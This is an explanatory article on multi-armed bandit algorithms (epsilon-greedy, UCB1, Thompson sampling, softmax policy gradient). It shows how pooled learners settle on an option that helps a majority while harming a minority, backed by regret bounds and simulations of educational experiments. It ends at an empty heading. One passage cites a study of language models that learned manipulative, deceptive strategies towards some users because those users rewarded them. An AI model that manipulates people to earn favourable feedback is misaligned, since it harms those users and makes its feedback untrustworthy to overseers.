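# Bandit learners and options that help a majority but harm a minority

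## What is a bandit learner, and what does it try to maximise?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one option from the same list and sees how well it did, without knowing in advance how good any of the options are. A bandit learner is an algorithm that makes these choices and uses the results of earlier ones to improve later ones. Websites use such algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements, and medical researchers use similar designs to assign treatments in adaptive trials. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because the problem resembles a gambler's choice among machines that look identical but pay out at different rates.

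A bandit learner tries to maximise its average reward. When its options affect people differently, that average can rise while some people end up worse off. Whether the learner then favours the option that harms them depends on what it receives as reward and what information it receives about each person.

### Options, rounds and rewards

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit problem, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner chooses one option and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each option has its own fixed probability distribution, and every time the learner chooses that option, the reward is a new draw from that distribution. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the probability of success describes the option completely. The learner observes nothing about the options it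 didn't choose, just as a doctor who sees a patient recover on one drug doesn't learn how another drug would have done.

The model also assumes that the people it serves are drawn independently from a fixed population. In Slivkins's medical example, these are patients who visit a doctor one after another. Slivkins flags this as an idealisation. It lets the model summarise a treatment's effectiveness by its mean over the whole population and treat every difference between patients as noise. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients in every group, while another works for 90% of one half of the population and 30% of the other half. Both produce a random stream of ones and zeros in which 60% are ones. A learner that sees only these rewards cannot tell the two treatments apart, however much data it collects.

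Because a learner gets feedback only on the option it chooses, it has to spend some rounds on options that currently look inferior. Researchers call this exploration, and they call choosing the option with the best record so far exploitation. A rule that only exploits can abandon the better option very early. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the rule tries each once. In one run out of five, the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. The rule then never returns to the better option, because that option's average stays at zero while the other's always stays above zero.

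In medicine the conflict is also ethical, because every exploratory round is a patient's treatment. Slivkins says the original application was medical trials that yield useful data while limiting harm to patients, and dates the field to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) instead traces the field to Herbert Robbins's 1952 work.

### Regret

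Researchers score a bandit learner by its regret, the reward it loses by comparison with always making the best choice. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of option a, μ* for the highest of these means, and a_t for the option chosen in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)]

If two options succeed 90% and 60% of the time, and a learner picks the worse one in 100 of 1,000 rounds, its regret is 100 × 0.3 = 30 successes. The formula uses the true means, not the observed rewards, so a run of bad luck doesn't increase regret. Nobody can calculate regret while the learner is running, because the true means are unknown, so it is used for analysis and simulation. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected total reward.

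Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) showed that simple algorithms achieve logarithmic growth after any number of rounds, not only in the long-run limit.

### One step of each standard algorithm

Four algorithms recur in this literature. To compare the first three, suppose 100 rounds have passed. Option X has succeeded in 44 of 80 tries, an average of 0.55. Option Y has succeeded in 10 of 20 tries, an average of 0.50.

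Epsilon-greedy usually picks the option with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If X has the higher average and ε = 0.1, it chooses X with probability 0.95 and Y with probability 0.05, then updates the average of whichever it chose. Slivkins objects that this exploration ignores the results so far, so a hopeless option gets as many random tries as a promising one. Auer and colleagues point out that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the random choices never stop. They fix this by shrinking ε roughly in proportion to one over the round number.

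UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") involves no random choice. It computes an index for each option and picks the highest:

index of option j = average reward of j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

Here n is the number of rounds so far and n_j is the number of times the learner has chosen option j. The second term is large for an option with few tries and shrinks with more tries, so UCB1 can pick an option because its average is high or because it has been tried only a few times. In the example, X scores 0.55 + 0.34 = 0.89 and Y scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. UCB1 picks Y despite its lower average because that average is much less certain after only 20 tries. The index can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

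Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's unknown success rate. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is convenient to use the Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Every option starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. A success adds 1 to the first parameter and a failure adds 1 to the second, so X is now at Beta(45, 37) and Y at Beta(11, 11). The algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and picks the option with the larger draw. Y's distribution has a lower centre but a wider spread, and its draw is the larger one about one time in three. Thompson sampling therefore chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the starting assumptions and the data (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*).

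Softmax policy gradient works differently, and keeps no average for each option. It stores a number H(a), called a preference, and chooses option a with probability

π(a) = e^H(a) / (sum of e^H(b) over all options b)

After choosing option a and receiving reward r, the learner compares r with the average r̄ of all rewards so far. With a step size α, it adds α(r − r̄)(1 − π(a)) to the preference for the chosen option and subtracts α(r − r̄)π(b) from the preference for every other option b. The chosen option becomes more likely after a reward above the running average and less likely after one below it. Starting from equal preferences, with α = 0.1 and a running average of 0.54, one success on X raises its probability from 50% to just over 51%, and one failure lowers it to just under 49%. On average, these small steps follow the gradient of expected reward upward. The rule is related to policy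 gradient methods, which Foster and Rakhlin call the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error.

### Contexts and consequences

A bandit problem is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the reward of its own round. For example, the treatment one patient receives does not affect the arrival of the next patient. In full reinforcement learning, a choice also changes the situation the learner faces next. A robot's motor signal determines where the robot stands a moment later, and a reward may depend more on a decision made fifty steps earlier than on the latest one. Unlike a bandit learner, the robot's learner therefore has to work out which of its past choices earned the reward.

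Contextual bandits lie between the two. Before each choice, the learner receives some features of the person, such as a medical history or a location, and it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an option to each set of features. Slivkins notes that this changes the objective. An option that suits some contexts very well may be terrible in others, so there is no point in looking for one good option. Suppose a news site has two equally common kinds of reader. Headline X draws clicks from 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and headline Y does the reverse. A learner that can tell the readers apart gets clicks from 70% of them, compared with 50% for a learner that can't, whichever headline it shows. Contextual bandits are widely used commercially, and Foster and Rakhlin list documented deployments of one family of them at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

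A pooled learner, also called group-blind or non-contextual, receives no information about group membership and keeps one estimate per option for everybody. All four algorithms above, as described, are pooled, though softmax policy gradient keeps a preference for each option instead of an estimate. A contextual learner receives features such as group membership before it chooses. Whether a learner counts as pooled depends on the grouping. For example, a system that conditions on age and postcode is still pooled with respect to a genetic variant that neither predicts.

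### Two groups, two options

The smallest model in which the interests of a majority and a minority collide has two options and two groups. One person arrives in each round, from the majority with probability s and from the minority otherwise. Option A is the status quo, and gives everyone the same chance of success. Option B raises that chance by g for members of the majority and lowers it by h for members of the minority. In the running example s is 0.8, g is 0.10 and h is 0.20, which gives these success probabilities:

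| | Majority (80% of people) | Minority (20% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A (status quo) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Which option has the higher average depends on whether s is above or below the break-even share, a threshold that g and h together determine.

In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah also start from the observation that the best option for one person may not be the best for another. But each choice in their model affects everyone at once, as when a company sets a policy for all its employees, rather than one person arriving at random. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) covers a two-option case of this kind, in which one group prefers the first option and everyone else prefers the second. The difference matters when borrowing results from these models, but it doesn't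 change how the options rank, because adding up rewards over a whole population gives the same order as averaging over random arrivals from it.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) models people from a majority and a minority arriving one at a time. The model assumes that some policy is best for everyone at once, so any harm to the minority must come from exploration. A pooled learner has no such guarantee in the running example, because no single option suits both groups.

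### Harm is not regret

Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best available one. Harm, as used here, means a worse outcome than the person would have had under the status quo option. The standard bandit problem treats its options as interchangeable, so someone has to name one as the status quo before harm can be defined.

If regret is measured against each person's best option, a majority member who gets A has a regret of 0.10 but is not harmed, because they only missed an improvement. A minority member who gets B has a regret of 0.20 and a harm of 0.20. These two figures are equal only because the status quo, A, is the minority's best option. If a third option, C, gave the minority 0.55, a minority member who got B would have a regret of 0.25, but the harm would still be 0.20. Under A, the same person would have a regret of 0.05 and no harm.

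That calculation used a different benchmark from the regret formula given earlier. The formula compares the learner's choice with the single option that has the highest mean over the whole population. Choosing that option adds zero regret in every round, even when the person who arrived would have done better with another. Raghavan and colleagues instead compare each choice with the best option available for the person in that round, and define minority regret as the part of the total that falls on the minority. A pooled learner can therefore have zero regret under the formula while its minority regret grows with every minority member it serves.

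Harm is also invisible in any single outcome. Of 100 minority members who get B, about 70 will fail, but about 50 would have failed under A too, and the data don't show which 20 or so failures are the extra ones. Foster and Rakhlin make the general point with their example of a doctor, who observes the effects of the treatments prescribed but never of those withheld. With group labels, one could at least compare the minority's failure rates under A and B. A pooled learner has no labels, so it receives a 0 for each of those 70 failures, just as it does when B fails for a member of the majority.

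## When does a standard learner settle on the harmful option?

A pooled learner settles on option B when B has the higher average reward across everyone it serves. Whether B's average is higher depends on the majority share s, the majority's gain g and the minority's loss h.

### The break-even share

Let a be the success rate of option A. Option B succeeds at rate a + g for the majority and a − h for the minority, so its average is

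μ(B) = s(a + g) + (1 − s)(a − h) = a + sg − (1 − s)h

Subtracting μ(A) = a leaves the difference between the two averages, which researchers call the gap:

Δ = sg − (1 − s)h = (g + h) × (s − h/(g + h))

The gap is positive when s is greater than the break-even share, h/(g + h). In the running example, this share is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. With a majority of 80%, B averages 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54 and A averages 0.50, so the gap is 0.04. With a majority of 60%, B would average 0.48, and the same learner would settle on A.

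The learner settles on B when the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's is greater than the ratio of the minority's loss to the majority's gain. In the running example, the majority is four times the size of the minority and the loss is twice the gain, so the learner settles on B. A's success rate cancels out, so the same condition applies when the two groups have different success rates under A.

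Hossain and colleagues give an extreme case of what they call the tyranny of the majority. Four of ten people get a reward of 1 from the first option and nothing from the second, and the other six get the reverse. Gain and loss are equal, so the break-even share is one half. Six of ten is above that share, so a classical bandit algorithm converges on the second option.

The threshold rises with the size of the harm, but more and more slowly. With g fixed at 0.10:

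| Minority's loss h | Break-even share | Higher average when the majority is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | B |
| 0.10 | 50% | B |
| 0.20 | 67% | B |
| 0.30 | 75% | B |
| 0.40 | 80% | tie |
| 0.50 | 83% | A |

When the loss is smaller than the gain, the threshold falls below one half, so B can have the higher average while harming most people. With a loss of 0.05, for example, this happens when B helps 40% of people and harms 60%.

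The table stops at 0.50 because a success rate can't fall below zero. If A succeeds half the time, the largest loss that can show up in the reward is 0.50, which puts the highest possible threshold at five sixths. A 90% majority is above that threshold, so the learner would prefer B even if it failed for every member of the minority, because B would still average 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, compared with 0.50 for A.

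In all of this, s stands for the majority's share of the feedback, which can differ from its share of the people.

### When the reward does not record the harm

The h in the formula is the loss recorded in the reward, which may be much smaller than the loss people suffer. If the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, a drug that leaves a patient no better and a drug that kills the patient both score 0. If the reward is a click, the learner receives no information about what happens after the click.

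Suppose a site tests a new headline style, B, against its old style, A. B raises the click rate by 0.10 in the majority, but it misleads the minority and lowers their click rate by 0.05. If the harm were counted in full, the minority's loss would be 0.50, and B would be better on average only if the majority made up more than 83% of users. With a majority of 80%, A is better on average. The learner uses only the recorded loss of 0.05, which lowers the break-even share to 33%, so it settles on B, which in this case is worse both for the minority and overall.

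If the minority clicks just as often as before, the recorded loss is zero and the learner settles on B however small the majority is. If misleading headlines attract more clicks from the people they mislead, the recorded loss is negative. An extra 0.05 from the minority would raise B's average to 0.59, so the harm would make B look better.

Two studies of more complex systems support this. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful content itself. Maximising click-through rate alone can still shift users' preferences towards harm, because the recommendations change what people want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models that learned harmful strategies because those strategies received positive feedback. These models were not pooled learners,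 since they could distinguish between users and behaved normally with the vast majority, but they do show that harmed people can give favourable feedback.

### Low regret means repeated harm

When B has the higher average, the only way to incur regret under the standard formula is to choose A. Each such choice costs the gap, so

R(T) = Δ × (number of rounds in which the learner chooses A)

Above the break-even share, a pooled learner's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the share of rounds in which it chooses A shrinks towards zero. Its choice doesn't depend on who has arrived, so on average the minority gets B as often as everyone else. A proof that the learner has low regret therefore also shows that it gives B, the harmful option, to nearly every member of the minority.

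Lai and Robbins's lower bound shows how rarely a good learner can choose A. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state it for rewards of 0 and 1. It covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, however small the power. In the long run, such an algorithm must choose A at least about

ln T / KL(μ(A), μ(B))

times on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one success rate from another:

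KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

One can read it as evidence per observation. If A really succeeds 50% of the time, each try of A adds, on average, KL(0.50, 0.54) units of evidence against the possibility that it succeeds 54% of the time, which would make it as good as B. Over T rounds the learner needs about ln T units before it can safely neglect A. For the running example,

KL(0.50, 0.54) = 0.5 ln(0.50/0.54) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.46) ≈ 0.00321

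With a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, and 13.8/0.00321 is about 4,300. A learner that matches the bound therefore chooses A about 4,300 times and B about 995,700 times. Of the 200,000 minority members who arrive, about 860 get A and about 199,100 get B. Since B lowers each one's chance of success by 0.20, about 39,800 more of them fail than if they had all gotten A.

The learner's regret over the same million rounds is 4,300 × 0.04, or about 172 successes, which is excellent by the usual standard. Minority regret is about 39,800. Choosing by coin toss would have a regret of 20,000 but would give B to only half as many minority members.

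Running the learner longer spares few additional people. Going from a million rounds to a billion adds only about 2,150 choices of A. About 430 of those go to minority members, while nearly 200 million other minority members get B. These counts come from a long-run formula, so an actual run of a million rounds would not match them exactly. But whatever the formula's constant, A's total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the number of people harmed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

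None of this is a mistake in the learner's estimates. B really does succeed 54% of the time, and A 50%.

### How each algorithm behaves in the long run

The standard algorithms differ in how quickly they give up on A, and a purely greedy rule may never find B at all. For the first million rounds of the running example, the theory gives roughly these figures:

| Learner | Rounds in which it chooses A | Minority members who get B, out of 200,000 |
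|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 50,000 | 190,000 |
| UCB1 | 13,500 | 197,300 |
| Thompson sampling | 4,300 | 199,100 |
| Greedy, if it locks onto B | almost none | almost 200,000 |
| Greedy, if it locks onto A | almost all | almost none |

Once B has the better record, epsilon-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1 continues to choose A in 5% of rounds indefinitely. Of the exploring algorithms in the table, it is the least efficient and harms the fewest people, but only because it explores at random. Of the 50,000 people who get A, about 40,000 belong to the majority and would have done better with B. Shrinking ε over time, which Auer and colleagues propose as a remedy for the linear regret, removes most of the minority's protection.

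UCB1 keeps returning to A, at ever longer intervals. It picks the option with the higher index, which keeps the two indices close to equal in the long run. B's average is 0.04 higher, so A's uncertainty term must be about 0.04 larger than B's. After a million rounds, this is the case when A has had about 13,500 tries, which makes its term 0.045 and B's 0.005. A's term then rises slowly with the number of rounds until UCB1 tries A again. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that the actual split between the options approaches the one that this balance implies. Auer and colleagues proved a looser guarantee, that UCB1 chooses the option with the lower average at most about 8 ln T/Δ² times, or 69,000 times in a million rounds. Even at that limit, about 186,000 minority members would get B.

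Patterson's Georgia Tech research poster, *Recommendation Systems with Unfairness and Feedback Loops*, applies this to a recommender that shows one item at a time to a majority and a minority with different favourites. According to Patterson, pooled UCB and maximum likelihood estimation, which fits a model to past clicks, both converge on the majority's item whenever the majority is more than half of the users. The probability of showing the minority its preferred item goes to zero, and the difference between the two groups' total utility grows at least in proportion to time. The break-even formula gives the same cutoff of one half when both groups' preferences are equally strong. Patterson also says that minority items lose exposure "regardless of their value", which is too strong as a general statement. If the minority cares enough more than the majority, and its clicks reflect this, the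 threshold rises above the majority's share and the learner settles on the minority's item.

Thompson sampling shifts away from A faster than UCB1. Each further try of A narrows A's distribution around 0.50, so a draw from it beats a draw from B's less and less often. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling's regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound for rewards of 0 and 1, settling a question open since 1933. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, analysed a version that uses normal distributions and proved that the number of times it tries a worse option approaches 2σ² ln T/Δ² in each run, not only on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. In the running example σ is about 0.5, and the formula again gives about 4,300.

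Softmax policy gradient also settles on B if it runs for long enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to the option with the best average for any constant step size, but the step size affects how long this takes. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) cites a result by Baudry and colleagues that guarantees logarithmic regret with two options when the step size is below the gap between their averages. The same result shows that the guarantee can fail above the gap. Here the gap is 0.04, so a step size of 0.1 would be too large for this guarantee. With a step size of 0.02, Lattimore's own bound limits regret over a million rounds to about 245 successes, which means at most about 6,100 choices of A. That bound applies to a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm that doesn't use the running average as a baseline.

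With more options, policy gradient becomes less reliable. Lattimore analysed a bandit with two good options with similar averages and many bad ones. Unless the step size is tiny, on the order of the squared gap between those averages, the algorithm "picks a winner" between the two good options roughly at random while it is eliminating the bad ones. By then the other good option's probability may be so small that the learner hardly ever tries it again. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extended the positive result to ordinary rounds, again for very small steps. A system choosing among A, B and many useless options could thus spend a very long time on either A or B, even though in theory it must reach B eventually.

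A purely greedy learner has no such guarantee, because one failed first try can rule out an option permanently. Suppose the learner tries each option once and then breaks ties at random. In 23% of runs, A succeeds on its first try and B fails, so the learner settles on A. In 27%, the opposite happens and it settles on B. In another 23%, both fail, and the learner settles on whichever option succeeds first after that. In the remaining 27%, both succeed, and the learner takes longer to settle. In total, at least 34% of runs end permanently on A and at least 39% on B.

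These odds can change with the group of the first person to get B, because that person's result can determine which option everyone afterward gets. The chance that the learner locks onto A immediately is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% if that person belongs to the majority and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% if they belong to the minority.

This kind of accident is rarer when the gap is wide. In an example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the greedy rule has an 81% chance of making no further mistakes after its initial tries, and at least a 1% chance of never finding the best option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that whether such failures are possible depends on whether there is a "decoy". A decoy is an alternative set of success rates under which the worse option would be the best one but would produce exactly the same rewards as it does now. In the running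 example, a world where A succeeds 50% of the time and B 45% is a decoy. A learner that chooses only A gets the same data in that world as in the real one, so nothing it observes will lead it back to B. This failure happens to spare the minority from harm, but the majority loses the improvement.

### Slow and unstable learning near the threshold

As the majority share falls toward two thirds, the gap Δ shrinks to zero, and the learner needs far more data to find out which option is better. Kalvit and Zeevi give the usual rule of thumb that telling two options apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. The last column below uses their formula for how UCB1 divides its choices.

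| Majority share | B's average | Gap | Observations needed (about 1/Δ²) | UCB1's share of A after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.570 | 0.070 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.540 | 0.040 | 625 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 0.510 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 67% | 0.501 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 43% |

Even at 80%, UCB1 settles on the harmful option slowly. By the same formula, it still chooses A in about 38% of rounds after 1,000 rounds, 23% after 10,000 and 7% after 100,000. A short trial can therefore look fairly balanced, even though the algorithm would give the harmful option to almost everyone if it ran longer.

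Near the threshold, the two options have almost the same average reward, so a learner loses little by choosing the wrong one. But the effect on each person doesn't shrink. At a majority share of 67%, the averages differ by 0.001, while B still lowers each minority member's reward by 0.20 and raises each majority member's by 0.10.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling also respond differently to a tie. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated two options with identical success rates, running each algorithm 20,000 times for 10,000 rounds each. In most runs, UCB1 chose each option about half the time. Thompson sampling varied across runs from almost never choosing the first option to almost always choosing it.

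The reason is easiest to see when both options always succeed. If Thompson sampling has chosen A n times and B m times, the probability that it chooses A next is (n + 1)/(n + m + 2). The option with more tries is more likely to be chosen next, so an early lead can last. Every split, from all A to all B, is equally likely. If both options always fail, the probability is (m + 1)/(n + m + 2) instead, which favours the option with fewer tries and pulls the split back towards one half. For the normal-distribution version, Han proved that A's share of the choices remains random in the long run when the two averages are exactly equal.

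In a population right at the break-even share, UCB1 would give B to about half of the minority in nearly every run. Under Thompson sampling, one run might give B to almost all of the minority and another to almost none. An operator who deploys the system once gets one of these outcomes and cannot know in advance which. Kalvit and Zeevi note that versions of Thompson sampling show this randomness for gaps up to about 1/√T. Over a million rounds, that is a gap of 0.001, as in the bottom row of the table.

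### Why the rewards give no warning

When rewards are 0 or 1 and each person contributes one outcome, even a careful learner cannot tell from B's rewards that B works well for most people and badly for the rest. A particular sequence of k successes and m failures has probability 0.54^k × 0.46^m, exactly as it would if B succeeded 54% of the time for everyone, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases.

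Many other populations would produce the same data. For example, B could succeed 60% of the time for a majority of 90% and never for a minority of 10%, which also averages 0.54. A learner can't distinguish an option that harms nobody from one that fails an entire group using the rewards alone.

Tracking the spread of the rewards as well as their average doesn't help. Auer and colleagues tested a variant of UCB1, called UCB1-tuned, that estimates each option's variance and explores less when the variance is low. But a 0-or-1 reward with average p always has variance p(1 − p), so B's variance is 0.2484 in both the running example and the homogeneous population. In the running example, differences between the groups account for 0.0144 of this and chance within the groups for the other 0.2340, while in the homogeneous population it is all chance.

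Richer data could reveal the mixture. Suppose each person used B twice, with independent results, and the learner could link the two. The share of people with two successes would be 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 30.6% in the mixed population and 0.54², or 29.2%, in the homogeneous one. Several thousand people would be enough to detect that difference. A reward on a continuous scale, such as a change in blood pressure, might show two separate clusters. The standard algorithms would not use either sign, because they choose by average reward. Someone would have to look for the pattern separately, and would then learn that B affects people differently, but not which people it harms.

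### What every group-blind learner loses

*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) proves that no pooled algorithm can solve the problem. In its model, a platform shows each arriving user a fixed number of items from a catalogue, and users may belong to several groups at once. Proposition 5 shows that whenever the best selection for the whole population is not the best for some group, every group-blind policy falls behind a personalised one by an amount that grows in proportion to time.

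A group-blind policy has no information about the person who has just arrived, so its choice is independent of that person's tastes, given the history so far. Its expected reward in any round therefore can't exceed that of the best single selection for the whole population, even if its estimate of every average is exact.

A policy with group information can do strictly better. It can give members of the group that the population's favourite doesn't suit their own best option, and give everyone else the population's favourite. This raises the average reward per round by the group's share of arrivals multiplied by how much its members gain from the switch. Both numbers are positive and stay the same in every round, so the shortfall grows linearly with the number of rounds.

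In the running example, a policy that gives B to the majority and A to the minority averages 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58 successes per round. No group-blind policy can average more than 0.54, so over a million rounds any such policy falls at least 40,000 successes short. A good pooled learner loses about 172 more while it is learning, and the standard regret formula counts only this additional loss.

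Proposition 5 covers how much reward is lost but not who loses it. With two options, the loss per round is the smaller of sg and (1 − s)h. The minority bears this loss above the break-even share, where the learner settles on B. Below that share, the learner settles on A and the majority misses its improvement, which is a loss but not a harm. The loss is greatest at the break-even share, where it reaches 0.067 per round in the running example. The two options also look most alike to a pooled learner at that share, so the averages give the least sign of the loss when personalisation is worth the most.

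Proposition 6 gives an instance with a large loss. Two thirds of users belong to the majority and one third to the minority. (This two thirds is unrelated to the running example's threshold.) In the simplest version, the platform shows one item at a time. One item is worth 1 to the majority and nothing to the minority, and another is the reverse. Personalised recommendations earn 1 from every user. A group-blind policy can do no better than always showing the majority's item, which earns an average of two thirds. Always showing that item loses a third of the achievable reward in every round and gives the minority nothing.

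Showing more items doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the platform shows five items from a catalogue of eight, of which two please everyone, three please only the majority and three please only the minority. A personalised selection is worth 5 to each user. The best group-blind selection is the two common items and the majority's three, which is worth 5 to each majority user and 2 to each minority user, for an average of 4.

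Ling and Ziani point out that the same kind of loss can remain after a platform starts using group information. If people within a group differ in ways the platform doesn't observe, the best it can do is serve the group's average member. It then falls behind a fully personalised policy at a constant rate, for the same reason that a group-blind policy falls behind one that uses group information.

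## What have simulations found?

The theory describes what a learner does over thousands or millions of rounds, but many real experiments involve only a few hundred people. Simulations suggest that a pooled learner can put a minority at a disadvantage even in experiments that small. *Getting too personal(ized)* (Li, Yee and colleagues, 2023) simulates the situation closest to the two-group problem. Its learner chooses which of two versions of a piece of educational software to give each student. It receives a reward of 1 if the student succeeds, for example by finishing the homework, and 0 otherwise. The learner uses Thompson sampling, either in a pooled form or in a contextual form that is given some of the student's characteristics.

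### Two groups that need different versions

In one of their scenarios, each version suits one group, with these success probabilities:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Version 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues varied the minority's share from 10% to 50% and ran each setting 1,000 times, with 50, 250 and 1,000 students. They didn't name a status quo, but if a school already used version 1, switching to version 2 would raise each majority student's chance of success by 0.20 and lower each minority student's by the same amount. Because the gain and loss are equal, the break-even share is one half, and a pooled learner should favour version 2 whenever the minority's share is below that.

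In a simulation with 250 students and a small minority, the pooled learner gave minority students the version that suited them only 15% of the time. If the minority is 10%, about 21 of its 25 students got the wrong version. A pooled learner treats both groups alike, so majority students got the right version about 85% of the time. These shares imply a success rate of about 0.57 for the majority and 0.43 for the minority. Random assignment would have given both groups 0.50, so the learner raised the overall average to about 0.56 but left the minority worse off.

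The learner could quickly identify the version with the higher average because the two averages were far apart. With a 10% minority, version 2 succeeds 58% of the time overall and version 1 succeeds 42% of the time. By the usual rule of thumb, telling them apart takes about 40 observations, compared with 625 in the running example. The learner also chose version 1 less often than the long-run theory would suggest. For 250 rounds, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 107 choices of the worse option, compared with about 38 here (15% of 250). Over a few hundred rounds, the formula can overestimate how often a learner tries the worse option.

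The contextual learner did better for the minority, but by less than one might hope. It used a logistic regression to predict success from each student's characteristics, which Li and colleagues call features. The table compares the learners' results in simulations with 250 students and a 10% minority. The success rates follow from how often each learner chose the right version.

| Method | Minority students who get the version that suits them | Implied minority success rate |
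|---|---|---|
| Pooled learner | 15% | 0.43 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.50 |
| Contextual learner, one feature | 57% | 0.51 |
| Contextual learner, five features | just under 50% | 0.50 |

Only one of the five features affected the outcome, and the learner had to identify it using data from about 25 minority students. Over the whole run, it did slightly worse for them than a coin toss, but much better than the pooled learner.

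The contextual learner had more to learn from when the groups were equal in size. With one feature, it chose the right version for 61% of the first 50 of 250 students and 88% of the last 50. With ten features, these figures fell to 53% and 68%.

### Equal groups and unequal luck

When the two groups were the same size, the pooled learner gave each group its better version about 50% of the time. This is an average over 1,000 runs, and a single class could look very different.

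*Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) compared Thompson sampling with random assignment, running each setting 500 times. When two options were equally good, every split of students between them was roughly equally likely under Thompson sampling, as in Kalvit and Zeevi's much longer simulations.

When a learner pools data from two equal groups with opposite needs, each version succeeds half the time overall, so the learner receives the same kind of data from both. If every split between the versions is equally likely, then in about one class in five, one group gets its better version at least 90% of the time and the other gets its own at most 10%.

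Simulations in *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments* (Shaikh, Modiri and colleagues, 2019) also showed that pooled bandits may help one group, such as students with high prior knowledge, while hurting another. Contextual bandits improved outcomes for each subgroup, and their data were nearly as good as a randomised trial's for working out which students should get which option.

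### Better averages and more harm

Rafferty and colleagues studied whether bandits could spare students from inferior teaching during an experiment, and how this would affect the statistics. They did not simulate groups with opposite needs, but their results for rewards of 0 and 1 also apply to mixed populations, because a pooled learner can't distinguish a mixed population from a uniform one with the same averages.

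In one comparison, the two options succeeded 35% and 65% of the time. After 176 students, Thompson sampling had assigned an average of 15 to the worse option. Rafferty and colleagues compared this with the common research practice of splitting the first 88 students at random, then moving everyone to the winner if the difference is statistically significant. If it wasn't, their simulation picked one option at random for the remaining students. This practice assigned 52 students to the worse option.

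Now suppose that option A succeeds 35% of the time for everyone, while option B succeeds 80% of the time for the 80% of students in the majority and 5% of the time for the minority. The average success rates are still 35% and 65%, so the learner behaves the same way. Of about 35 minority students, Thompson sampling would give B to 32, while the conventional trial would give it to 25. Thompson sampling is better for the average student because it abandons A faster, but this makes it worse for the minority, who succeed more often with A.

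The bandit's records also make A look worse than it is. After 968 students, the recorded success rate of the worse option averaged 28%, although its true rate was 35%. When an option does badly early by chance, the bandit tries it less often, leaving fewer chances for later results to correct the record. For normally distributed rewards, Rafferty and colleagues found that the better option's record stayed close to the truth. If the same holds here, anyone using these records to decide whether to keep A available would see B leading by about 37 points when its real lead is 30.

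It would also be hard to tell from the records whether B harms a group. Even for the average difference between two options, bandit data produced a statistically significant result in only 57% of runs, at a sample size where an equal split would be expected to produce one in 80%. A comparison within the minority would have to rely on the few minority students who got A.

The break-even formula assumes that people arrive in random order. Rafferty and colleagues also ran simulations in which students with higher outcomes tended to arrive later, as might happen if weaker students started their homework first. Even when the two options were equally good, standard tests then found a significant difference in up to 95% of runs.

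This happens because one option gets ahead by luck and the learner starts giving it to more students. As stronger students arrive, most of them get that option and improve its record, while the other option's record still comes mainly from weaker students. When stronger students came first, each option's record got worse with use, so the learner went back to the other one and false alarms became less common.

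### When one version suits everyone

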